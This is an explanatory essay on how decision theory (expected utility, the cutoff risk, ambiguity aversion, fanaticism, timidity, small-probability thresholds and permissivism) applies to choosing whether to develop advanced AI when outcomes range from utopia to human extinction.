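# Decision-making when AI outcomes span utopia and extinction

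## The choice and the standard way to calculate it

Advanced artificial intelligence may bring enormous benefits, and it may kill everyone. Many people think both are possible, including some who run the companies that build it. For a government or company deciding whether to go ahead, the same action could therefore lead to the best period in human history or to human extinction. Decision theory, a field shared by philosophy and economics, studies how to choose when the results of an action are uncertain. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. People disagree about what to put into that rule and whether to trust it when extinction is a possible result.

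Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also listed loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among its serious risks. He thinks that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. In 2023 he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joined more than 350 researchers and executives in signing a statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

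Neither the hope of utopia nor the fear of extinction rests on a record of similar events. An insurer can price a fire policy because many houses have burned down, but there is no record of past civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that there is no consensus on how likely an AI catastrophe is, though some individuals offer figures. For example, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* attributed an estimate of more than 10% within ten years to a departing Anthropic safety researcher.

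Some critics would keep such figures out of government. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, grant that by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late, but they argue that governments have to prioritise and don't spend much time worrying about alien invasions. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the numbers on the ground that they let people track who predicts AI progress well. That seems right for progress in general but less helpful for extinction, because nobody would be alive to score a forecast that came true. A government that declines to name a probability still has to choose a policy, and decision theory can at least show which estimates of the risk would justify that policy and which would not.

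### Outcomes, probabilities and utilities

An outcome is one way things could turn out, described in as much detail as matters to the person choosing. A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, such as "go ahead, with a 30% chance of extinction and a 70% chance of success." A dice game or lottery has probabilities fixed by its design, but the probabilities of AI outcomes can only be degrees of belief, meaning how confident a person is, on a scale from 0 to 1, given their evidence.

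Some outcomes come in amounts, such as lives saved or years lived. The expected value of a prospect is the amount in each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up, so that a 2% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 20 lives. But a person may not care about amounts in strict proportion. The second thousand years of life might matter less to them than the first. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the lights of whoever is choosing, and expected utility is the same sum with utilities in place of amounts:

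expected utility = (probability of outcome 1 × its utility) + (probability of outcome 2 × its utility) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the usual way to assign utilities with an example of three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They choose between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the lottery's odds are adjusted until they like both options equally. If that happens when Cardiff has a three-in-four chance, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The method gives only the relative distances between outcomes. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

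### The common bet

A very simple bet makes the calculation concrete. Call it the common bet. The status quo is worth 1 for certain. Going ahead with advanced AI leads either to success, worth 10, or to extinction, worth 0. Write p for the probability of extinction. Going ahead has the higher expected utility if

(1 − p) × 10 + p × 0 > 1

which simplifies to p < 0.9. The cutoff risk, the highest probability of extinction at which someone following the rule would still go ahead, is 90%. At even odds of killing everyone, going ahead scores 5 against the status quo's 1, and it isn't close.

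That startling answer comes mostly from the three utilities rather than the rule. They make success a gain of 9 over the status quo and extinction a loss of only 1, and the cutoff is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The zero point is arbitrary, so scoring extinction at 0 doesn't mean that extinction is neutral.

The calculation can also be circular. Anyone who finds their utilities by the holiday method and places the status quo a tenth of the way from extinction to success has already said they are indifferent between the status quo and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of success. The 90% cutoff they get from the calculation is the one they put in. They can learn something from it only if their utilities have another source, such as years of life or numbers of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*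 (2022) sets out the old dispute over whether utility measures a real quantity of that sort or is only a convenient way to represent preferences.

### Why expected utility is the standard rule

One traditional defence of maximising expected utility is that, over thousands of bets, people who do it fare better than people who don't. This defence has become somewhat less popular, and it applies poorly to extinction because no further bets can follow. The more common defence starts from conditions that a reasonable person's preferences ought to meet.

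Transitivity is the condition that anyone who prefers B to A, and C to B, should also prefer C to A. A government would violate it by preferring slow AI development to a ban, fast development to slow, and a ban to fast development. Starting from a ban, it would switch to slow development, then to fast, and then pay something to get the ban back. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the government ends up where it began, minus the payment, and its preferences would lead it to repeat the cycle.

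Independence is the condition that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an asteroid will destroy humanity next year, whatever anyone does about AI. A person who would go ahead with AI if there were no asteroid should still go ahead despite this risk, because the risk is the same whether or not they do.

People often violate independence, even though it sounds hard to deny in the abstract. The economist Maurice Allais found the best-known case in the 1950s. In a version with 100 numbered tickets, most people would take a sure $2,400 over a gamble with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. Removing the $2,400 prize from the 66 tickets that pay it under both options leaves a choice between 34 tickets for $2,400 and 33 for $2,500. Many of the same people then switch to the larger prize, so they have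 reversed their choice because of something the two options shared. Their reason is understandable, since the single losing ticket hurts more when it spoils a certainty, and people still disagree about whether the mistake lies in the choices or in the independence condition.

A further condition, continuity, rules out any outcome so bad that a person would refuse even the smallest chance of it in exchange for a modest gain. Many people say they would never risk their life for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries some chance of death. Someone who says that no benefit could justify any added risk of human extinction rejects continuity, and their cutoff in the common bet is zero.

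In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person can compare every pair of options, and their preferences satisfy transitivity, continuity and independence, then there is some set of utilities for which they always choose the option with the highest expected utility. Their theorem covers lotteries with given probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar result, under somewhat different conditions, for choices where nobody supplies the probabilities, which is the case that matters for AI. He showed that a person's preferences then fix their degrees of belief as well as their utilities. Neither theorem settles what the utilities should be. A person who values success at 10 and a person who values it at 1.5 can both satisfy every condition, but they will disagree about whether to build the AI.

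### What moves the cutoff

The table keeps the rule fixed and changes only the inputs.

| Assumption | Status quo | Success | Extinction | Cutoff risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common bet | 1 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Success is a modest improvement | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 33% |
| Success is far better | 1 | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Extinction is much worse | 1 | 10 | −10 | 45% |
| Extinction is worse still | 1 | 10 | −100 | 8% |
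| Future generations count, and do well with or without AI | 91 | 100 | 0 | 9% |
| The same, with a 20% risk of extinction from other causes | 72.8 | 100 | 0 | 27% |

The cutoff is most sensitive to the value of success when that value is low. Raising it from 1.5 to 10 moves the cutoff from a third to nine tenths, but a further tenfold increase adds only nine percentage points. If the value of success can grow without limit, the cutoff can get arbitrarily close to 100%, which is one way to arrive at fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good. Lowering the value of extinction lowers the cutoff. A person who thinks of extinction as everybody losing their remaining years might reasonably leave its value at 0. Someone who also cares about the end of everything that people have built would set it lower, and the cutoff can then fall below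 10% without any change in how they reason about risk.

The cutoff also depends on whose interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two perspectives. On a person-affecting view, we count only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, we also count the interests of future people whose existence depends on the choice. Suppose that humanity has a long future unless AI cuts it short, and that on the impersonal view this future adds 90 to the value of both the status quo and success. The gain from success is still 9, but the loss from extinction rises to 91, so the cutoff drops from 90% to 9%.

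Caring about future generations doesn't always favour caution. If advanced AI would make every later generation ten times better off too, and there were no other way to get there, the status quo would be worth 91 and success 910, and the cutoff would return to 90%. The case for caution also depends on believing that a good future will still be possible if we wait, either because people can flourish without advanced AI or because they can build it later. Even so, the two perspectives often differ in the expected direction, with concern for future generations favouring more caution. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an analysis of when to deploy AI that matches human abilities in general, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

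The common bet also wrongly treats the status quo as safe. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that humanity would face some risk of extinction even without AI. Suppose that other dangers carry a 20% chance of extinction and that successful AI would remove them. In the common bet, the value of the status quo then falls from 1 to 0.8, and the cutoff rises only from 90% to 92%. If we also count future generations, the cutoff triples from 9% to 27%, because those dangers would destroy much more.

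*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and so rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. This is a fair objection to the bet. A risk below the cutoff shows only that going ahead is better than the status quo, and a third option may be better than both. In the common bet, building now with a 20% risk has an expected utility of 8. If two more years of safety work would halve the risk, building later has an expected utility of 9, minus any loss from the delay. If that loss is less than 1, a developer who builds now because 20% is well under 90% has chosen the worse of the two ways to build.

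### Risk and ambiguity

This arithmetic needs a single number for p. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished choices under risk, where the probabilities are given, from choices under uncertainty, where people have to rely on their own beliefs. The difference hardly matters in Savage's approach, since a degree of belief goes into the formula exactly as the odds on a roulette wheel would. But many people treat the two differently because they are averse to ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

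In Daniel Ellsberg's classic demonstration, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense if they think black is less likely than red, but the second makes sense only if they think black is more likely, so no single probability for black fits both. They seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

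An example with two tennis matches shows why this might be reasonable. A bettor knows both players in the first match well and knows they are evenly matched, but she has never heard of either player in the second. Her best guess is 50% for both matches, but only the first guess is based on evidence, so she might reasonably bet only on that match. An estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from AI seems much more like her guess about the second match.

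People who can't accept what the standard calculation implies for AI can depart from it in three broad ways. They can change the utilities so that each further improvement in the outcome adds less than the last. For instance, replacing each payoff in the common bet with its square root lowers the cutoff from 90% to 68%. They can keep the utilities but give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities, so that a 10% chance of extinction might count as if it were 20%. Or they can compare the options across a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 50%, instead of using a single one.

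## A sequence of bets at ever longer odds: fanaticism and its alternatives

If success in the common bet were worth a million times as much as the status quo, someone who maximises expected utility would accept a 99.9999% chance of extinction to try for it. Most people find that absurd and would like a rule that avoids it. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) showed that every such rule has a strange consequence of its own.

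"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That seems like a very good trade, so she accepts. He then offers 100 years with the probability reduced by another 0.1%, then 1,000 years with the same reduction, and so on. An hour later she has made 50,000 trades.

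| Trades made | Years of life on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

She dies that night. Each trade multiplied her expected years of life by 9.99, so someone who maximizes expected years would never have stopped trading. Each trade also looks good by itself, since she gets ten times the life for a tiny extra risk. But it's hard to believe that the last ticket is better than the first.

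### The three-way choice

The story leads to a general result, which has a short proof, that every theory for ranking prospects is at least one of fanatical, timid and non-transitive. A theory is fanatical, or "reckless" in Beckstead and Thomas's terminology, if for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, some larger payoff at that probability is better than the sure one. A theory is timid if, however strictly we define "slight", there are cases where a slight loss of probability outweighs any gain in payoff.

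1. Suppose a theory isn't timid. Then there is some standard for a slight loss of probability, say 0.1%, at which a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for the loss.
2. Pick any sure payoff and any target probability, such as one in a trillion. Cutting the probability by 0.1% at a time gets from certainty to one in a trillion in 27,618 steps.
3. At each step, choose a payoff large enough to make the new prospect better than the one before. Step 1 guarantees that there is one.
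4. If the theory is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first. So a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous payoff is better than the sure payoff. We could have picked any payoff and any probability, so the theory is fanatical.

The proof assumes that payoffs can grow without limit, but it doesn't depend on expected utility or on the devil's particular numbers. Anyone who accepts this assumption must take all of the devil's trades, turn down at least one that looks excellent, or give up transitivity and face the money pump. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set the last option aside, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously.

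### Which rules are fanatical and which are timid

Someone who maximises expected value is fanatical if value has no upper limit. They would give up a sure payoff for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize more than a trillion times as valuable. Many moral theories put no limit on value. A total utilitarian, for example, judges a world by the sum of the wellbeing in it, so each extra happy life adds as much as the one before.

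Making extra years count for less and less doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose a person's utility rises by one point whenever her years of life are multiplied by ten. She would turn the devil down after about a thousand trades, when she has a 37% chance of 10^1,000 years. But he could get her to accept every trade by increasing the years faster, because her utility has no upper limit.

A ceiling on utility does help. Suppose every possible life, however long, has a utility below 100, and she already has a sure life worth 99.95. Any life the devil offers at a probability of 0.999 has an expected utility below 99.9, so she refuses no matter how many years he adds, which makes her timid. Within expected utility theory, bounded utility is the only way to avoid fanaticism.

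Whether caution about risk prevents fanaticism depends on how the caution works. Under risk-weighted expected utility, Lara Buchak's rule for giving worse outcomes extra weight, a tiny probability of a prize may get much less weight than the probability itself. The weight is still above zero, so a large enough prize can make up for it. A person who follows this rule is therefore still fanatical unless their utility has an upper limit.

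People who ignore every probability below some threshold are timid in an especially abrupt way. They trade probability for payoff normally until the next trade would take them below the threshold, and then they refuse it however large the payoff.

### The case for fanaticism

Few philosophers have defended fanaticism for its own sake, but *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) does, starting from a case that makes it look terrible. In Dyson's Wager, a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first would spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second studies how to run computations on positronium, an exotic form of matter that the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested could support life in the far future. A donation to it would have a tiny chance of bringing about infinitely many blissful lives.

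If we value worlds by their total wellbeing and maximise expected value, the research is the better choice. This holds even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100, and even if the bednets saved a billion people. It also holds if the number of blissful lives is finite rather than infinite, as long as the number is large enough.

Wilkinson shares the intuition against fanaticism but doubts that it deserves much trust, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. These are clearly mistakes, but they concern chances that matter in ordinary life. They give us reason to trust the intuition less, but little reason to think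 that a chance of 1 in 10^100 should govern a decision.

The positive case for fanaticism starts with a moral version of the devil's trades, in which the payoffs are lives saved. Wilkinson concedes that an opponent could reject one of the trades, and that this might seem a small sacrifice. The stronger arguments are meant to show that the sacrifice is larger than it seems.

One of them, from Beckstead and Thomas, breaks a single trade into small steps. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid person thinks that no 9.9% chance would be better, however many lives it might save. The first change to the raffle makes a winning ticket save 10,000 people, except that 1% of the time the rescue partly fails and saves 999. That is surely an improvement. The second makes a winning ticket save 100,000, or 998 if the rescue partly fails. Each change multiplies the main payoff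 by ten and, in the unlikely case of a partial failure, saves one fewer person. After 1,000 changes, a failed rescue saves nobody, and the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. If every change was an improvement, the timid person was wrong. I find this more troubling than the devil's version, because there is so little to object to at any step.

Bounded utility also leads to extreme caution at ordinary odds. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the ceiling, and consider two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the ceiling is close enough, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years of happiness, so the first bet is better.

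Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to one of two problems. If fanaticism is false, there is some sure good that no prize at a certain tiny probability can beat. If a prize at that probability could still beat a smaller sure good, then multiplying all the payoffs by the same number can reverse a ranking, which seems odd if the payoffs are equally valuable lives. Bounded utility has this problem. If no prize at that probability could beat any sure good, however small, then somewhere between certainty and the tiny probability there are two almost identical probabilities such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one. Ignoring small probabilities leads to this second problem.

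### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

The Egyptology objection began as an argument against judging a population by its average wellbeing. On that view, whether it is good to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since they are part of the average. Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism have a similar problem.

If utility is bounded, the choice between two policies can depend on past lives that neither would affect. Suppose the utility of a world with n good lives in its whole history is n ÷ (n + 100), which can never reach 1. A safe policy would add 100 lives for certain, and a risky one has a 20% chance of adding 1,000. If there are no other lives, the safe policy is better, with an expected utility of 0.50 against about 0.18 for the risky one. If 10,000 people had good lives in ancient Egypt, the risky policy is better, because it raises expected utility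 by about 0.0002 and the safe one by about 0.0001. A government using this rule would therefore need historical evidence about past lives before choosing between the policies.

Some bounded utility functions avoid this particular reversal, but Beckstead and Thomas give a version that applies to timid theories in general. Suppose a distant galaxy, which we can't affect, will contain a million happy lives with some probability p. We can create a million trillion lives here in exactly the cases where those distant lives exist, or a million lives here in a case where the distant lives don't exist, which is a trillion times less likely. The first option offers a trillion times as many lives at a trillion times the probability. But if we also count the distant galaxy, the second option gives a slightly higher chance of a million lives, while the first gives a slightly lower chance of vastly more.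 For some choice of numbers, a timid theory doesn't rank the first option higher.

I find this the most persuasive part of the case for fanaticism. It assumes that lives we can't affect shouldn't change which of our options is better, which is much easier to accept than any claim about one chance in 10^100. But this assumption faces problems once we allow gambles with infinitely many possible prizes.

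### St Petersburg gambles

The best-known gamble of this kind is the St Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets 2 units of utility if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected utility is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Every prize is finite, though, so the game is better than any prize the player can win.

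Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic faces such gambles even without accepting expected utility. For any good, fanaticism implies that there is a first prize so large that a ½ chance of it is better than that good, a second so large that a ¼ chance of it is better than the first, a third so large that a ⅛ chance of it is better than the second, and so on. A single gamble can combine these prizes at the same odds, ½ for the first, ¼ for the second, and so on. This gamble is at least as good as a ¼ chance of the second prize alone, which is better than getting the first prize for certain. The same reasoning applies to every other prize, so the gamble is better than each of its possible results.

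This conflicts with a principle that looks hard to deny: if one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than the other prospect. The principle implies that this gamble is better than itself. The fanatic could instead give up the principle that one prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, but that seems even worse.

Fanaticism also creates a practical problem. Suppose a fanatic has a ticket for such a gamble and, after it pays out, is offered the chance to exchange the prize for a ticket to a similar gamble with slightly poorer prizes. They will make the exchange no matter what they have won, because they prefer even the poorer gamble to any definite prize. So they always end up with the poorer gamble, when they could have kept the prize from the better one.

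### Russell's analysis

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) used gambles like these to test the argument from distant galaxies. That argument rests on separability, the general principle that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when we add the same distant events to both. Russell showed that separability leads to a contradiction if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

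A St Petersburg game, W, creates 2 happy lives with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. Gambles X and Y depend on W and one extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life, and if it lands tails, X creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. Y does the same with heads and tails swapped. X has a ½ chance of creating 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3, a ⅛ chance of 7, and so on. At each of these probabilities W creates one more life, so W is better than X, and by the same reasoning it is better than Y. By separability, W here and a copy of W with the same outcome in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create exactly twice as many lives as W, the same total as the two Ws, so neither combination can be better than the other.

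A fanatic can reply that separability holds for gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is all the argument for fanaticism needs. This reply is consistent, but the reason for believing separability was that distant lives seemed irrelevant, and that doesn't depend on how many outcomes a gamble has.

Russell found the same pattern in another of Wilkinson's arguments, about the ancient Indus Valley. Historians know so little about life there that a long shot can be at least as likely as a sure good to bring the world's total value up to any given level, and more likely to reach some levels. An opponent of fanaticism should then prefer the long shot, while knowing that they would stop preferring it whatever historians discovered. Wilkinson thinks this is absurd, but fanatics do the same thing. Given two independent St Petersburg gambles, they prefer the one with slightly better prizes, yet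 whatever prize it turned out to pay, they would rather have the other gamble.

So general versions of both principles count against fanaticism, while restricted versions support it. Russell doesn't claim to know which side is right. Barrett is more willing to reject fanaticism. *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism work only against its less plausible alternatives, and that others raise problems that fanaticism also faces.

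### Infinite payoffs

A fanatic will also give up any finite good for any chance of an infinite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas derive this in two steps. For any sure finite good, the fanatic prefers a tiny chance of some larger finite good. An infinite good is better still, so the fanatic must also prefer the same chance of that. A fanatic will turn down a gamble on a given finite prize if the chance is too low, but will accept any chance above zero of an infinite one.

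Suppose our descendants reach the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They could use their resources to build an extremely good but finite utopia, or to research how to achieve infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably put nearly everything into the research. As the research kept failing, they would become more confident that it was hopeless, but they would carry on because they might never be completely certain.

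For now, the consequences of fanaticism may be milder. Keeping humanity alive and flourishing is probably good for both finite and infinite purposes, so a fanatic might support much the same policies as everyone else. But their reasons would be very strange. A fanatic's main reason to prevent climate change might be that future people could find a way to create infinite value, and the harm to billions of people would come second.

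Fanaticism can also spread to people who doubt it. Suppose someone gives a fanatical theory a 1% chance of being correct and treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, maximising expected utility across the theories they take seriously. If any one theory's utilities have no upper limit, neither does the weighted sum, so this person will end up with fanatical preferences too. Beckstead and Thomas note that people could avoid this by following only the theory they find most plausible. It may be better to conclude that expected utility is the wrong way to handle disagreement between moral theories.

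### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith, in 2014, and Bradley Monton, in 2019, revived the idea. People already seem to do something close to this, since few of us plan our day around the chance of a meteorite strike.

Smith argues that people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any decision rule has to allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so with a margin of error we may also ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, which would let us ignore slightly larger probabilities, and so on until we could ignore everything. Smith's preferred version also doesn't rule out fanaticism. When a choice has finitely many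 outcomes, he would set the threshold below the probability of the least likely one, so the rule deals with St Petersburg gambles but leaves the devil's last ticket as attractive as before.

A fixed threshold rules out fanaticism, but it's hard to say where it should be. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a person ignores a chance of 0.00001 or less but will still give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance at a large enough prize. Beckstead and Thomas point out that taking the second bet is hardly less objectionable than taking the first. A threshold also makes saving one life at a probability slightly above it at least as good as saving 10^80 lives at a probability slightly below it.

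The rule also depends on how we group outcomes. A 10% chance of extinction from AI is well above any sensible threshold. But we could divide it into 2,000 equally likely scenarios by year, cause and the system involved. Each would have a probability of 1 in 20,000, and someone with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids this problem, called tail discounting. It ranks the outcomes of each prospect from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of probability at each end, except to break ties.

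Breaking ties answers an objection raised by the philosophers Yoaav Isaacs and Petra Kosonen. If we ignore unlikely outcomes entirely, we can be indifferent between two options even though one is at least as good in every case and better in an unlikely one. For example, we would see no reason to take a free vaccine against a sufficiently rare disease. Tail discounting avoids this problem, but Kosonen also objects that any rule that ignores small probabilities violates independence and leaves people who follow it open to money pumps.

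The traditional defence of maximising expected value is that it does best in the long run. Monton replies that we live only once, and not for long enough for bets like the devil's to work out. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for a person's own life, but thinks it is weaker in morality, because how the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, whose long shots can average out. This averaging works for donors making separate bets on different charities, but not for a risk of human extinction.

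Repetition is also a problem for anyone who ignores small risks one at a time. Suppose humanity runs 1,000 experiments, and each has an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of causing extinction. A regulator that ignores risks below 1 in 10,000 could approve every one of them, even though the total risk is almost 5%. Applying the threshold to the whole series would avoid this, but then the decision depends on which experiments belong to the series, and the regulator may not know how many will follow.

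### Permissivism

If both fanaticism and its alternatives have serious problems, perhaps rationality requires neither. The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends this view in the book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Cambridge University Press, 2026). Tarsney argues that a range of attitudes to extreme risks is permissible, but that the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and anti-fanaticism are not.

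Full fanaticism fails because St Petersburg gambles lead fanatics into sequences of choices that leave them with a worse prospect than they could have had. The most general form of anti-fanaticism holds that there is some sure improvement that is always better than a sufficiently small shift in probability, however much is at stake. This applies both to betting everything on one long shot and to actions that make an already fairly likely good outcome very slightly more likely.

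An earlier paper, *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023), argues that this view is incompatible with a few very plausible principles, one of which is that preferences shouldn't go round in a circle. Suppose someone always prefers saving one more life for certain to any shift of 1 in 1,000 in the probability of an outcome. There are 1,000 equally likely scenarios, and we save 1,000 people in each. This person would think it an improvement to save one more person in every scenario but 1,000 fewer in the first, because the loss has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. They would also think it an improvement to make the same change again with the loss in the second scenario, and so on through all 1,000. Every scenario has then gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,000, so we are back where we started after 1,000 supposed improvements.

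A wide middle ground remains. People may maximise the expectation of any bounded utility function, as long as better outcomes get higher utility. They could set the ceiling on utility so high that they act like a fanatic in any situation they are likely to meet, or low enough that they turn down most long shots. They may also have incomplete preferences, with no settled view about some extreme gambles, provided they don't choose a sequence of options that is clearly worse than another.

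I think permissivism is the most reasonable response to the arguments, but it gives very little guidance. Suppose that the values 0, 1 and 10 in the common bet measure how good extinction, the status quo and success are, and that we can assign any utilities that preserve their order. We can then get any cutoff risk strictly between 0% and 100% by placing the status quo nearer to extinction or nearer to success. A permissivist can criticise a developer for inconsistency, but not simply for accepting a 50% chance of killing everyone. Any objection to that would have to come from ethics or from facts about what is at stake.

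### Tiny probabilities and the common bet

Rejecting fanaticism doesn't by itself change the answer to the common bet. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 10% and ignores any probability below 1 in 10,000. The 10% chance of extinction and the 90% chance of success are both far above that threshold, so going ahead still has an expected utility of 9, against 1 for the status quo, and the cutoff risk remains 90%.

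The threshold makes a difference only with more extreme utilities. If success is worth a million, the threshold makes the person slightly more cautious. They ignore any chance of success below 1 in 10,000, so the cutoff falls from 99.9999% to 99.99%. But if success is worth 10 and extinction is worth minus a million, the threshold makes them less cautious. They would otherwise go ahead only if the risk of extinction was below about 9 in a million. Now they ignore any risk below 100 in a million, so they would accept a risk about 11 times as high.

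People sometimes compare worries about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal life in heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. The comparison is fair if the risk is one in a trillion. It doesn't apply to people who think the risk is 10%, like the departing Anthropic researcher, because almost everybody takes a 10% chance of death seriously in ordinary life. A very good outcome isn't very unlikely on that estimate either, so someone who wants to stop the developer can't use the objection to the devil's bets, that the odds are too long, and needs a different one.

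## Acting on a tiny change in the chance of a vast future

Whether a decision about extinction risk involves a tiny probability depends on how much the decision-maker can change that risk. If the risk is 10%, a government that could halt AI development everywhere could remove almost all of it. A company that stops while its rivals carry on might lower it only to 9.9%, and one engineer who resigns might change it by less than one part in a billion. The effect of a national law could fall anywhere in between, depending on whether developers move abroad.

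A rule that ignores small probabilities doesn't let someone disregard small changes in probability. Suppose a donor could lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9999%. Both figures are far above any sensible threshold, so the donor has to count extinction whether or not they donate, and the difference of one in a million remains. Tail discounting leaves the same difference. The donor would need a rule that ignores small differences between probabilities, which leads to the circle of 1,000 supposed improvements.

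### Counting present and future lives

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives an example that needs no assumptions about the distant future. Just after winning a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety, and he then founded an institute for mathematicians who want to work on it. Gowers, who agreed to join its advisory panel, reasons that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

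Gowers's figure is 0.001 multiplied by about 8.3 billion people, or about 8.3 million lives in expectation, which treats the 0.1% as a tenth of a percentage point. If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, they would still save 830,000 lives in expectation. Shared equally among 1,000 mathematicians, Gowers's figure comes to 8,300 lives each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2025 that its most cost-effective programme, which provides vitamin A supplements, saves a life for about $3,500. At that price, each mathematician would do as much good as a $29 million donation. The 0.1% is the weak point, since nobody knows how much mathematicians can reduce the risk, and nobody could measure the reduction afterwards.

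In 2013 Bostrom made a similar calculation that also counted future people. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there could be at least 10^16 more human lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

| Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 10^16 future people |
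|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a percentage point | 8.3 million | 10 trillion |
| One in a million | 8,300 | 10 billion |
| A millionth of a percentage point | 83 | 100 million |

Saving 83 lives is a very good result for one person's career, but a government could easily find a better use for a large budget. Saving 100 million would outweigh nearly anything else it could do. Counting future lives can also make expensive projects look like bargains. Suppose engineered diseases carry a 0.1% risk of extinction this century, and that spending $250 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. Each dollar then lowers the risk by 4 in 10^17, but with 10^16 lives at stake, the programme saves a life for every $2.50.

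These results depend on humanity surviving for a very long time once it gets past the present danger. If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, humanity will last about another 100 centuries on average. At a billion lives a century, that is 10^11 future lives rather than 10^16, and reducing the risk of extinction by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 1,000 of them.

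A common reply is that the danger may be unusually high now and fall later, perhaps because people will settle other planets. Even a 0.1% chance of this would bring the expected number of future lives back up to 10^13. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog assigns a 0.01% chance to Bostrom's much larger estimate of 10^52 happy people, which leaves 10^48 in expectation. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects that people who argue this way assign the probabilities without substantial new argument for the claims that critics have challenged.

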